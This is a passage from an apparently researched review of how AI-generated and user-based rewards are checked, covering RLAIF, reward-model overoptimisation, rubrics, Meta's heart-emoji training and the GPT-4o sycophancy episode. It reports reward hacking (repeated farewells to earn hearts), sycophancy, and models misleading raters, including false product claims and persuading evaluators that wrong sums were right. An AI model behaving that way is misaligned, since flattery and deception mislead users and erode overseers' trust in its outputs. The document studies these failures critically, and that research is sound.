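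The researchers had 25 people rate videos of trained agents, from 1 to 5, on whether the agent had followed the instructions. Agents trained from images alone averaged only 2.14. The best videos averaged between 3.4 and 4.9, depending on the task and the type of instruction. These could be identified only after people had rated them, so the higher figures show what the system can produce, while the average is a better guide to what a user would get from one attempt. The raters hadn't written the instructions, but they at least judged the agents against the request itself. To test the video model's comments, the researchers went back to a formula and found that the comments raised the rate of safe landings by 18 percent on average.

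Work from 2026 has mostly improved the search for reward functions while still relying on a measure of success. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses tree search to explore variations on reward programs, but its prompts include success rates and instructions to write a reward with a higher "task score". *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation and gives the language model each candidate's results on several metrics.

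Ma, Liang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model able to watch videos could replace the person who commented on the humanoid's gait. *PhySA* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its researchers had four commercial vision-language models score how simulated movement looked, using about 100 pairs of episodes per model. All four tended to give higher scores to jerkier movement, with an average correlation of 0.66, whereas Eureka's 20 viewers had preferred the humanoid with the steadier gait. The models also largely agreed with one another, so adding more AI judges would not have exposed the problem.

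## Summaries and dialogue, with paid human raters as the reference

A summary or a chatbot's reply has no built-in score, and few people would trust a formula to measure its quality. Language model researchers therefore usually treat the preferences of paid raters as the ground truth. Raters' choices between pairs of texts serve as the right answers for an AI judge, and raters also compare the finished models. They have no use for the texts themselves. Liu and colleagues note that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, but that their choices are noisy, subjective and vary from person to person.

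### An AI judge in place of human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of AI and human feedback, but it is now dated because it used Google's PaLM 2 models, which are several generations old. Bai and colleagues had replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and had not compared the two kinds of feedback directly. Lee and colleagues compared them on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones.

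Public human preference data already existed for all three tasks, from OpenAI for the summaries and from Anthropic for the dialogues. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from an AI judge, PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning.

To compare two summaries, the researchers gave the judge model instructions, the post and both summaries, and it wrote out its reasoning. They then measured how likely it was to continue with "1" or "2", so a label could be 0.6 to 0.4 instead of simply 1 or 2. They asked every question twice, once with the summaries in each order, and averaged the results. This mattered because PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18 percent of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56 percent, nearly always the second.

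Lee and colleagues checked the judge by measuring how often it agreed with the human labels. With the best prompts, it agreed 78 percent of the time on summaries, 69 percent on helpfulness and 72 percent on harmlessness. They compare the summary figure with the 73 to 77 percent agreement between people in OpenAI's collection. This comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on summaries where the human labeller had been highly confident, while the human range covers the whole collection.

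Worked examples in the prompt did not help with summaries, and eight of them lowered agreement with the human raters from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. Kwon and colleagues' negotiation judge, however, depended on its examples and their explanations. Lee and colleagues suggest that their judge could already recognize a good summary, so the examples were only a distraction. If so, a judge needs examples mainly when a user means something unusual by a word, which is rare among paid raters following general instructions.

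A higher agreement rate also did not guarantee a better reward. The smallest judge agreed with people on only 62.7 percent of summary pairs, yet raters preferred the model it trained over the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the model trained by the large judge. Adjusting for length brought both figures to 59 percent. Similarly, a reward model built on labels from a prompt that asked for reasoning predicted human choices less well than one built on labels from a plainer prompt (74.2 against 77.9 percent), but it trained the better summariser. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best way to assess a reward model's usefulness is to train on it and have people judge the result.

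### Scoring replies directly

Lee and colleagues also tried a variant with no reward model, in which the judge scores each response during training. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the single most likely number, the researchers averaged over all ten, weighted by their probabilities:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, then s is 7.1. The researchers rescaled s to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

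Training directly on the judge's scores avoids a problem with ordinary reward models, which learn from the model's outputs before training and become less reliable as training changes those outputs. When the smallest PaLM 2 was the judge, raters preferred the directly trained summariser to the one trained through a reward model 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after adjusting for length. In the helpfulness task, the judge was the same model that training started from, and the trained version still beat the original in 66 percent of comparisons, so a model can evidently recognise some improvements that it does not reliably produce.

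Direct scoring removes one source of error, the reward model trained to imitate the judge, but the policy still trains on the judge's own preferences.

### What the human raters preferred

For the final evaluation, three raters ranked each set of responses from the different models without knowing any correct answer. Their agreement was reasonable, at 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The baseline model had learned from examples but had no reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are estimates of the result if both responses had been equally long.

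| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The AI-trained and human-trained models each won about half of their direct comparisons. For the harmlessness task, raters judged each response on its own and marked 88 percent of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76 percent of the human-trained model's and 64 percent of the baseline's.

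Length explains a good part of the trained models' advantage in summaries. The models trained on human and AI feedback both wrote about 160 characters on average, compared with 132 for the baseline, and adjusting for length removed more than half of their lead. The adjustment may remove too much, because a longer summary can contain more of the post. Both kinds of feedback evidently led the models to write longer summaries, so comparing the two models only with each other would not have revealed this.

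The harmlessness result needs more caution. A refusal is harmless, so a model could improve this figure by helping less, the evasiveness Bai and colleagues had tried to avoid. The human-trained model had also learned from labels by Anthropic's crowdworkers, while other people, with their own instructions, did the rating. Some of the 12-point gap may come from the two groups judging harm differently. The result supports the claim that AI feedback can match a set of raters' idea of harm better than old human labels do, which is weaker than saying AI feedback is better than human feedback.

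An AI model also influenced which versions the raters saw. For each method, Lee and colleagues shortlisted four versions from training, had a language model estimate how often each beat the baseline, and read about a dozen outputs before choosing. This probably had little effect on the main result, but it means the human-trained model was also selected partly by an AI judge.

### What an even split leaves open

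Equal ratings are good evidence that a developer could have replaced the human labels with AI labels without these raters noticing a loss. This finding was important in practice because Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. The ratings are weaker evidence about users, partly because an even split could mean that every rater was indifferent, or that half strongly preferred one model and half the other.

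A single reward score cannot represent the second case. Suppose 60 percent of people want short summaries and 40 percent want detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of short summaries. A policy that maximises the reward will give everyone a short summary, including the 40 percent who wanted a detailed one. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not help those users.

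Two models can also earn the same ratings with different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that the model trained on human feedback sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's writer. The model trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer had not asked that. A blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these faults may not be typical. But someone who reads only the summary would presumably care more about an invented fact than a clumsy sentence, and would have no way to detect the invention.

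Lee and colleagues report that on one data set, the Stanford Human Preferences collection, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement over the baseline after they corrected for length. That collection infers preferences from the votes of Reddit readers, who were not paid to rate. Votes are a messy measure, since early comments attract more of them, and the researchers did not investigate the failure. Still, of the data sets they used, this one had the preferences closest to those of users.

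### Replacing the raters with a "gold" model

Human raters are too expensive for some questions. To find out when training on a reward model starts to make outputs worse, researchers would need people to rate outputs repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth.

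This "gold" model had six billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. Best-of-n generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, so a larger n optimises more strongly against the proxy.

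They measured how far optimisation had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which compares the probabilities that the original and optimised models give to each response. It is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the gold score R followed simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

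The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The gold score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

The table shows one such curve, with invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25. For illustration, the proxy score rises as 1.2d, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, though they were harder to fit. A gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the original model's average.

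| Responses to choose from (n) | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

As the number of responses grows from 150 to 60,000, the proxy score rises substantially while a third of the real gain disappears. A developer who could see only the proxy column would choose the last row. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

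They attribute the shape to two kinds of error. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise, then selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. With normally distributed scores, the fraction of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

which is one half when the two variances are equal. This makes the proxy too optimistic, but the gold score keeps rising. A fall requires something else, which they think is mostly optimisation reaching responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

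Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More labels generally helped too, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The common penalty on moving away from the original model achieved no more than stopping early. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. That favours AI feedback, because an AI judge can supply new labels cheaply.

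### The gold model is also a proxy

The gold model is another ground-truth reward that researchers chose, like the formula for versatile bargaining. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Their setting covers the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the one between the labels and what people intend.

The curves are strong evidence that optimising against an imperfect copy of a standard eventually makes results worse by that standard, but they don't show when users become worse off. That may well happen before the gold score peaks, because the gold model also learned from ordinary responses and may misjudge unusual ones. The gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep their results from transferring to real settings.

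*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It still used a model as the reference, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

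Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a larger supply of labels can buy. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. By their analysis, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the model further gains nothing, because the labels don't contain enough information to guide it. In the experiments, the highest gold score for each M closely followed √log M, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost equally well. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40 percent.

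The pattern largely held when Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed a third of the labels. They did not test a consistent bias, which extra labels would only reproduce more faithfully, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

### Vague and concrete questions

If AI judges could not reliably interpret a vague aim, two of them would often disagree about it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained chatbots on rewards from simulated users in three settings: a therapy app, general advice about risky behaviour, and political questions. The AI judge that supplied the reward was given a short description of the user, such as someone who wants to drink and is looking for a justification, and predicted how that user would rate the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10.

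A second judge scored the replies on more concrete questions. For the therapy and advice settings, the two questions were how far the reply encouraged the problematic behaviour and how far it discouraged it. The researchers then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 3,300 replies on the same questions. They report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of replies that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

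| Question | Original judge | τ with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would this user rate the reply? | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 12% |
| How far does it do the harmful thing? | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 82% |
| How far does it do the right thing? | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 16% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.44 means the judges ordered 72 percent of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.75 means 87 percent. Eshuijs and colleagues think the first τ is low because the prompt describes the user's wishes in one sentence and leaves out details such as what style the user likes or how they feel about clichés.

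That is plausible, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness. A small Llama model judged the vague question and GPT-4.1 mini judged the concrete ones, so the weaker judge may explain part of the difference. A clean test would have the same two models answer both kinds of question. The last column also shows that concrete questions don't guarantee similar scores. The two judges often ranked replies alike but used the scale differently.

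To check the judge's harm scores against human ratings, the three authors also rated 150 replies without seeing those scores. The judge's ranking correlated with the average of two authors' ratings about as well as the third author's did (0.83 and 0.82). However, the judge was more lenient. On advice about risky behaviour, its average harm score was 2.5 out of 5, while the authors' was 3.3. A developer could use such a judge to tell which of two chatbots encourages more harm, but a cut-off score of 3 would let through replies that people would reject.

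The authors did not make the same check for the vague question, and it would have been harder. They could apply a definition of encouragement, but they would have had to guess how a particular user would rate a reply, as the AI judge did. It was also difficult to reconstruct what the judge rewarded. In the political setting, how closely a reply echoed the user's politics explained 65 percent of the variation in reward. In the therapy setting, encouragement of the harmful behaviour explained only 5 percent, and adding simple features of the text, such as how many questions the chatbot asked, raised this to 24 percent.

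### Splitting a vague aim into a rubric

The rubrics mentioned earlier turn one vague question into several concrete ones. If cⱼ is 1 when a response meets item j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is the item's weight, the reward can be

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

For a summary, the items might be "includes the writer's main question" (weight 3), "adds no facts" (weight 3) and "stays under 40 words" (weight 1). A summary under 40 words that includes the question but invents the writer's age would score 4/7, or 0.57. An overall score of 6 out of 10 might be just as accurate, but it wouldn't show what was wrong.

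In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model use a reference answer to write a separate rubric for each training question in medicine and science. They then trained a small model on the resulting scores. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, this model did up to roughly 30 percent better in relative terms than one trained on a judge's single overall score.

Human experts support part of this result. OpenAI's HealthBench uses criteria written by 262 physicians, and an AI model grades answers against them. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with physicians on individual criteria about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But the reported gain is a higher score on another rubric. Doctors who read both models' full answers might prefer the higher-scoring ones, or they might object to something that no criterion mentions. The result therefore shows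 that gains carried over from model-written rubrics to expert-written ones, but it doesn't show that experts preferred the answers.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, question whether the rubric needs to be explicit. They train a language model to reason before it compares several answers, and regard rubric-based judging as a special case in which someone has written the criteria down. They report that models trained with this kind of judge did better than models trained with conventional reward models, including on instruction-following tasks with no checkable answer. But the judge learned from tasks with verifiable answers. Skill at spotting a wrong equation may carry over to noticing an ignored instruction, but it is less obvious that it would help in deciding whether a reply is tactful.

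Users can also edit a written rubric. The new hire who wants a "versatile" negotiator could delete "never repeats a proposal" and add "offers something the other side values". Kwon and colleagues' formula was in effect a one-item rubric that no user had seen.

### When raters approve wrong answers

Raters can also be mistaken by their own standards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. Both tasks had known correct answers. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing to these raters but no more accurate. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percent on the reading task and 18 percent on the programming task.

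This is a serious problem for any comparison decided by raters' judgments. If Lee and colleagues' raters had overlooked plausible but invented details, a model that invented more of them could have won more often. The raters had the original post in front of them, and Reddit posts are short, so the risk was probably smaller than with a long text or a program. On a task with no known answers, though, the researchers would have reported the same rise in approval as progress.

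The time limit probably caused the errors, and careful experts would probably make fewer. Lee and colleagues recommend trained experts as the standard in medicine and law. But ordinary paid raters also work quickly, and live users, whose approval some developers now train on, may check even less.

Another reply is that raters need help more than time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the human judge could not read. People who followed the debates chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the question. Persuasive models misled judges less when an opponent could point out their mistakes. The experiment again relied on questions with one right answer. In a debate about which of two summaries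 reads better, the winning side might not win for good reasons.

Using an AI judge does not remove the problem. Rentschler and Roberts's model learned to persuade its evaluators that wrong sums were right, even when four evaluators were combined. Researchers can use a small set of careful human judgements to estimate and correct an AI judge's average error, but only if the human raters notice what the judge missed.

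## Chatbots trained on the approval of live users

Unlike paid raters, people who use a chatbot want something from it, and a popular chatbot has millions of users, so their reactions might supply the missing ground truth. In the two main cases below, the approval comes from people, so the cases test whether users' approval is a good reference, not whether an AI judge is accurate.

### A heart as the reward

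In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot to write replies that users would mark with a heart emoji. Users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, can add this emoji, called a Love Reaction, by pressing and holding on a reply. The researchers wanted a signal from users because expert annotators may not share users' priorities. They describe the Love Reaction as a practical proxy and do not claim that it measures satisfaction directly.

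Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages get a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They over-represented hearts so that these made up 10 percent of the examples. A reward model called P[Love], built on the small model Llama 3 8B, then learned to estimate p, the probability that a reply would get a heart. The penalty for each example was

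−log p if the reply got a heart, and −log(1 − p) if it did not

A label of 0 is weak evidence that a user disliked a reply. Since 999 messages in 1,000 get no heart, many of those must be replies that people were happy with.

The labels also came from separate conversations, so a heart might reflect the user's good mood or an earlier reply. To see how much this mattered, the researchers removed one response from each pair in a public collection of paired preferences. A reward model trained on the remaining responses was only 3 percent less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on full pairs. This is reassuring, although the labels in that collection had come from direct comparisons.

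### Forecasting hearts, then training on them

P[Love] predicted users' reactions well. Han and colleagues used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.80. A developer could use such a model to estimate how users would react before releasing a new version.

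The researchers then trained the larger Llama 3 70B on three rewards: helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' preferences, and P[Love]. They made three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love], and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
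| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent in the moderate version and 28 percent in the aggressive one. The evidence for the smaller gain is weak. The researchers calculated its p-value of 0.034 as if every prompt were independent, but they assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of 0.02 among a user's reactions would raise the p-value above the usual 5 percent threshold. The 28 percent gain would remain statistically significant even if the correlation were much stronger.

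Han and colleagues write that hearts rose by up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but this is too favorable to the aggressive version, whose helpfulness score fell by 0.25. They report the drop as 16 percent, which means little because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. If the difference were the same for every prompt, then under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the aggressive version's reply to the baseline's about 44 percent of the time, which is a real but moderate loss.

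### How the chatbot attracted hearts

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of this may be a real improvement for people who wanted a warm companion. But the researchers found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, so they relied on the other two rewards for helpfulness and safety.

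The chatbot also learned to say goodbye to earn hearts. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation that had gone well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times and the aggressive version says goodbye each time.

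The researchers report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. As a possible remedy, they suggest counting P[Love] only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. This would probably stop the repeated farewells, but the annotators' preferences would again determine which user reactions count.

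They had chosen hearts partly because of a link with retention, meaning whether people keep using the chatbot. New users with a 10-point higher ratio of hearts on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who like a chatbot may simply give more hearts and stay longer. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the effect would be tiny. Assuming the ratio is the share of messages with a heart, the 28 percent gain added only 0.028 percentage points, which by the same formula would raise the odds of staying by

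1.08^(0.028/10) − 1 ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

Han and colleagues do not report how many users of each version stayed, and leave training on retention to future work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure when it trained on users' approval. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

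OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory of users and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, NetHack agents had cheated when trained on a combination of two rewards that each seemed harmless alone.

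OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward favours a frank reply over a flattering one by 2 points, while the thumbs reward favours the flattering reply by 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply wins by 1 point (1.6 against 0.6). With equal weights and the same two rewards, the flattering reply wins by half a point (1.5 against 1.0), so training pushes the model towards flattery instead.

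Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and A/B tests seemed to show that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers who spent time talking with the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

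By Sunday 27 April, early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

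### Why a few testers noticed more

Running an A/B test on a million people instead of ten divides the random error by about 316 (the square root of 100,000), but it does not correct for users' shared liking for flattery. The testers had longer conversations, knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, and could mention things nobody had asked about, as participants in a good pilot study can.

One episode cannot show that small studies are generally better. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a vague warning is easier to take seriously after a failure. Users also helped expose the fault within days of the full release. So the number of people probably mattered less than what they could report. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked a reply, so it cannot convey that the model now agrees with everything, as a written complaint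 can.

According to commentary on the update in the newsletter Interconnects, another probable cause of sycophancy is that the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, though the question is understudied. The main strength of Kwon and colleagues' pilot study was that users judged the agents they had asked for. A stranger has less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at the user, but also knows less about what the user wanted. Replacing users with strangers might therefore reduce sycophancy but move the reference further from the user objective.

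### Approval now and approval later

A person's first reaction to a reply can differ from what they think of it after living with the consequences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls this later judgement reflective endorsement, and defines it as how far a person still supports what happened when judging it by the preferences they hold at a chosen later time. The choice of time matters because someone might still resent a chatbot's blunt advice after a week but be glad of it after a year.

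Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this gap among users of Anthropic's Claude. They sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI model flagged interactions in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs, made value judgements for them, or taken over personal decisions. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

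The ratings differed when there was evidence that harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, for example to a former partner, and then come back to say they regretted it. Conversations where users had acted against their own values like this scored well below average. But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average, and most of those users still held the beliefs. Later endorsement is therefore not a perfect reference either, because a chatbot can change the views people later use to judge the conversation.

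This study can't establish that users preferred the risky replies, because each rating covered a whole conversation, users saw no alternative replies, and the AI model sometimes misclassified conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 deliberately difficult prompts, the share of risky replies did not change substantially, so the preference model neither reproduced the tendency in the raw ratings nor corrected it.

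*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of how users' ratings change over time. In this randomised trial, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to form a relationship. After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

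So warmth did appeal to users, but less than their first impressions suggested. Users of the warmer versions also became more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better after the month. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

Return visits are a doubtful substitute for considered approval. People come back to useful tools, but the trial suggests that some may also come back to a chatbot they enjoy less than before. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It also says it has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

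### The case for live feedback

Live users still know things that nobody else does, such as why they asked, whether the code ran and whether the reply was too long for them. They also bring problems that a developer would not think to test. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and this remains useful even if a thumbs-up sometimes rewards flattery. Overruling users is also risky, because a developer who dismisses their approval as short-sighted has to replace it with some other view, which may be the developer's own.

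Asking a better question can also make immediate ratings more reliable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm chatbots more engaging but no more helpful than the cold ones, and the comparison of helpfulness stayed stable throughout the month. A developer who asked only about enjoyment would have chosen a warmer model, even though the helpfulness ratings gave no reason to. Helpfulness ratings did fall over time for conversations about emotional topics, so asking about helpfulness works less well there.

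Combining several signals helps because each can miss something. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined the effect of slow replies. On a comparison site run by the French Ministry of Culture, waiting time had no detectable effect on which answer people voted for. A vote between two answers cannot reflect a delay that affects both. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, people were less likely to continue when heavy traffic delayed the reply.

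### Using later outcomes

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that immediate preferences work well when success is obvious at once, as with working code. For personal advice, they want developers to offer an optional mode that aims at later outcomes, such as less regret or progress towards a goal. Users would choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections. The main technical difficulty is credit assignment. If someone has twenty conversations about leaving a job, leaves, and regrets it three months later, it is hard to tell which reply, if any, to penalise.

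Evaluation is easier because it does not need to trace an outcome to one reply. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial in which people had one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about a breakup, while a control group completed a survey-only version. Immediately afterwards, 61.7 percent of the chatbot group and 19.3 percent of the control group reported a sudden insight. A week later, the figures were 55.7 and 22.8 percent among those who replied. Most of the advantage lasted, so immediate reactions aren't always misleading. But a week is a short time for judging advice about a relationship, and people who found the session useless may have been less likely to answer the follow-up.

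Netflix already uses estimates of long-term satisfaction in training. *GenRec* (2026) describes a language-model-based system that ranks what to recommend. Each past choice by a viewer counts for more or less in training, depending on how strongly that kind of choice has been associated with good long-term outcomes. In simplified form,

total loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …

where ℓ is the ranking error on one example and w is its weight. The researchers use these estimates because the actual long-term measures are noisy and arrive late. This is a sensible compromise, but the estimates are themselves proxies, and a pattern learned from past viewers may change once the system starts to influence what people watch.

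Another option is to simulate the outcome before asking for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using AI feedback from Llama 3.1 70B, which played the shopper. When the simulated shopper rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the quality of the purchases fell. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the advice, both satisfaction and quality rose. The researchers also report that people in an online study were more satisfied and made better choices with the chatbot trained this way.

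The method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims about the product. It also depends on knowing what a good outcome is. The researchers gave a score of −1 if the shopper bought a product that lacked what they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. This formula is reasonable for televisions, but for advice about leaving a partner, someone would first have to decide which outcomes to simulate and what the person should learn about them before rating the advice.

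## Checking an AI-supplied reward with a small set of human judgements

A developer who has no formula for what users want can still ask people to judge a modest number of examples and compare the AI-supplied reward with their answers. The developer can use the trajectory alignment coefficient to make this comparison before training an agent on the reward. After training, the developer can use prediction-powered inference, in which a few human labels correct a large number of AI labels of the trained policy's behaviour. Both methods work without a true reward, but their results depend on which judgements the developer collects and who makes them.

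### Comparing two rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the coefficient for projects in which one person knows what the agent should do and another has to write or choose the reward. The person who knows the task ranks some recorded trajectories from best to worst. A program adds up the reward along each trajectory, discounting later steps as in training, and ranks the trajectories by their totals. The coefficient, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, then compares the two rankings pair by pair:

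coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose the new hire ranks five negotiations by how versatile Alice was, which gives ten pairs to compare. If the reward orders eight pairs the same way as the new hire and reverses the other two, with no ties, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/√(10 × 10) = 0.6.

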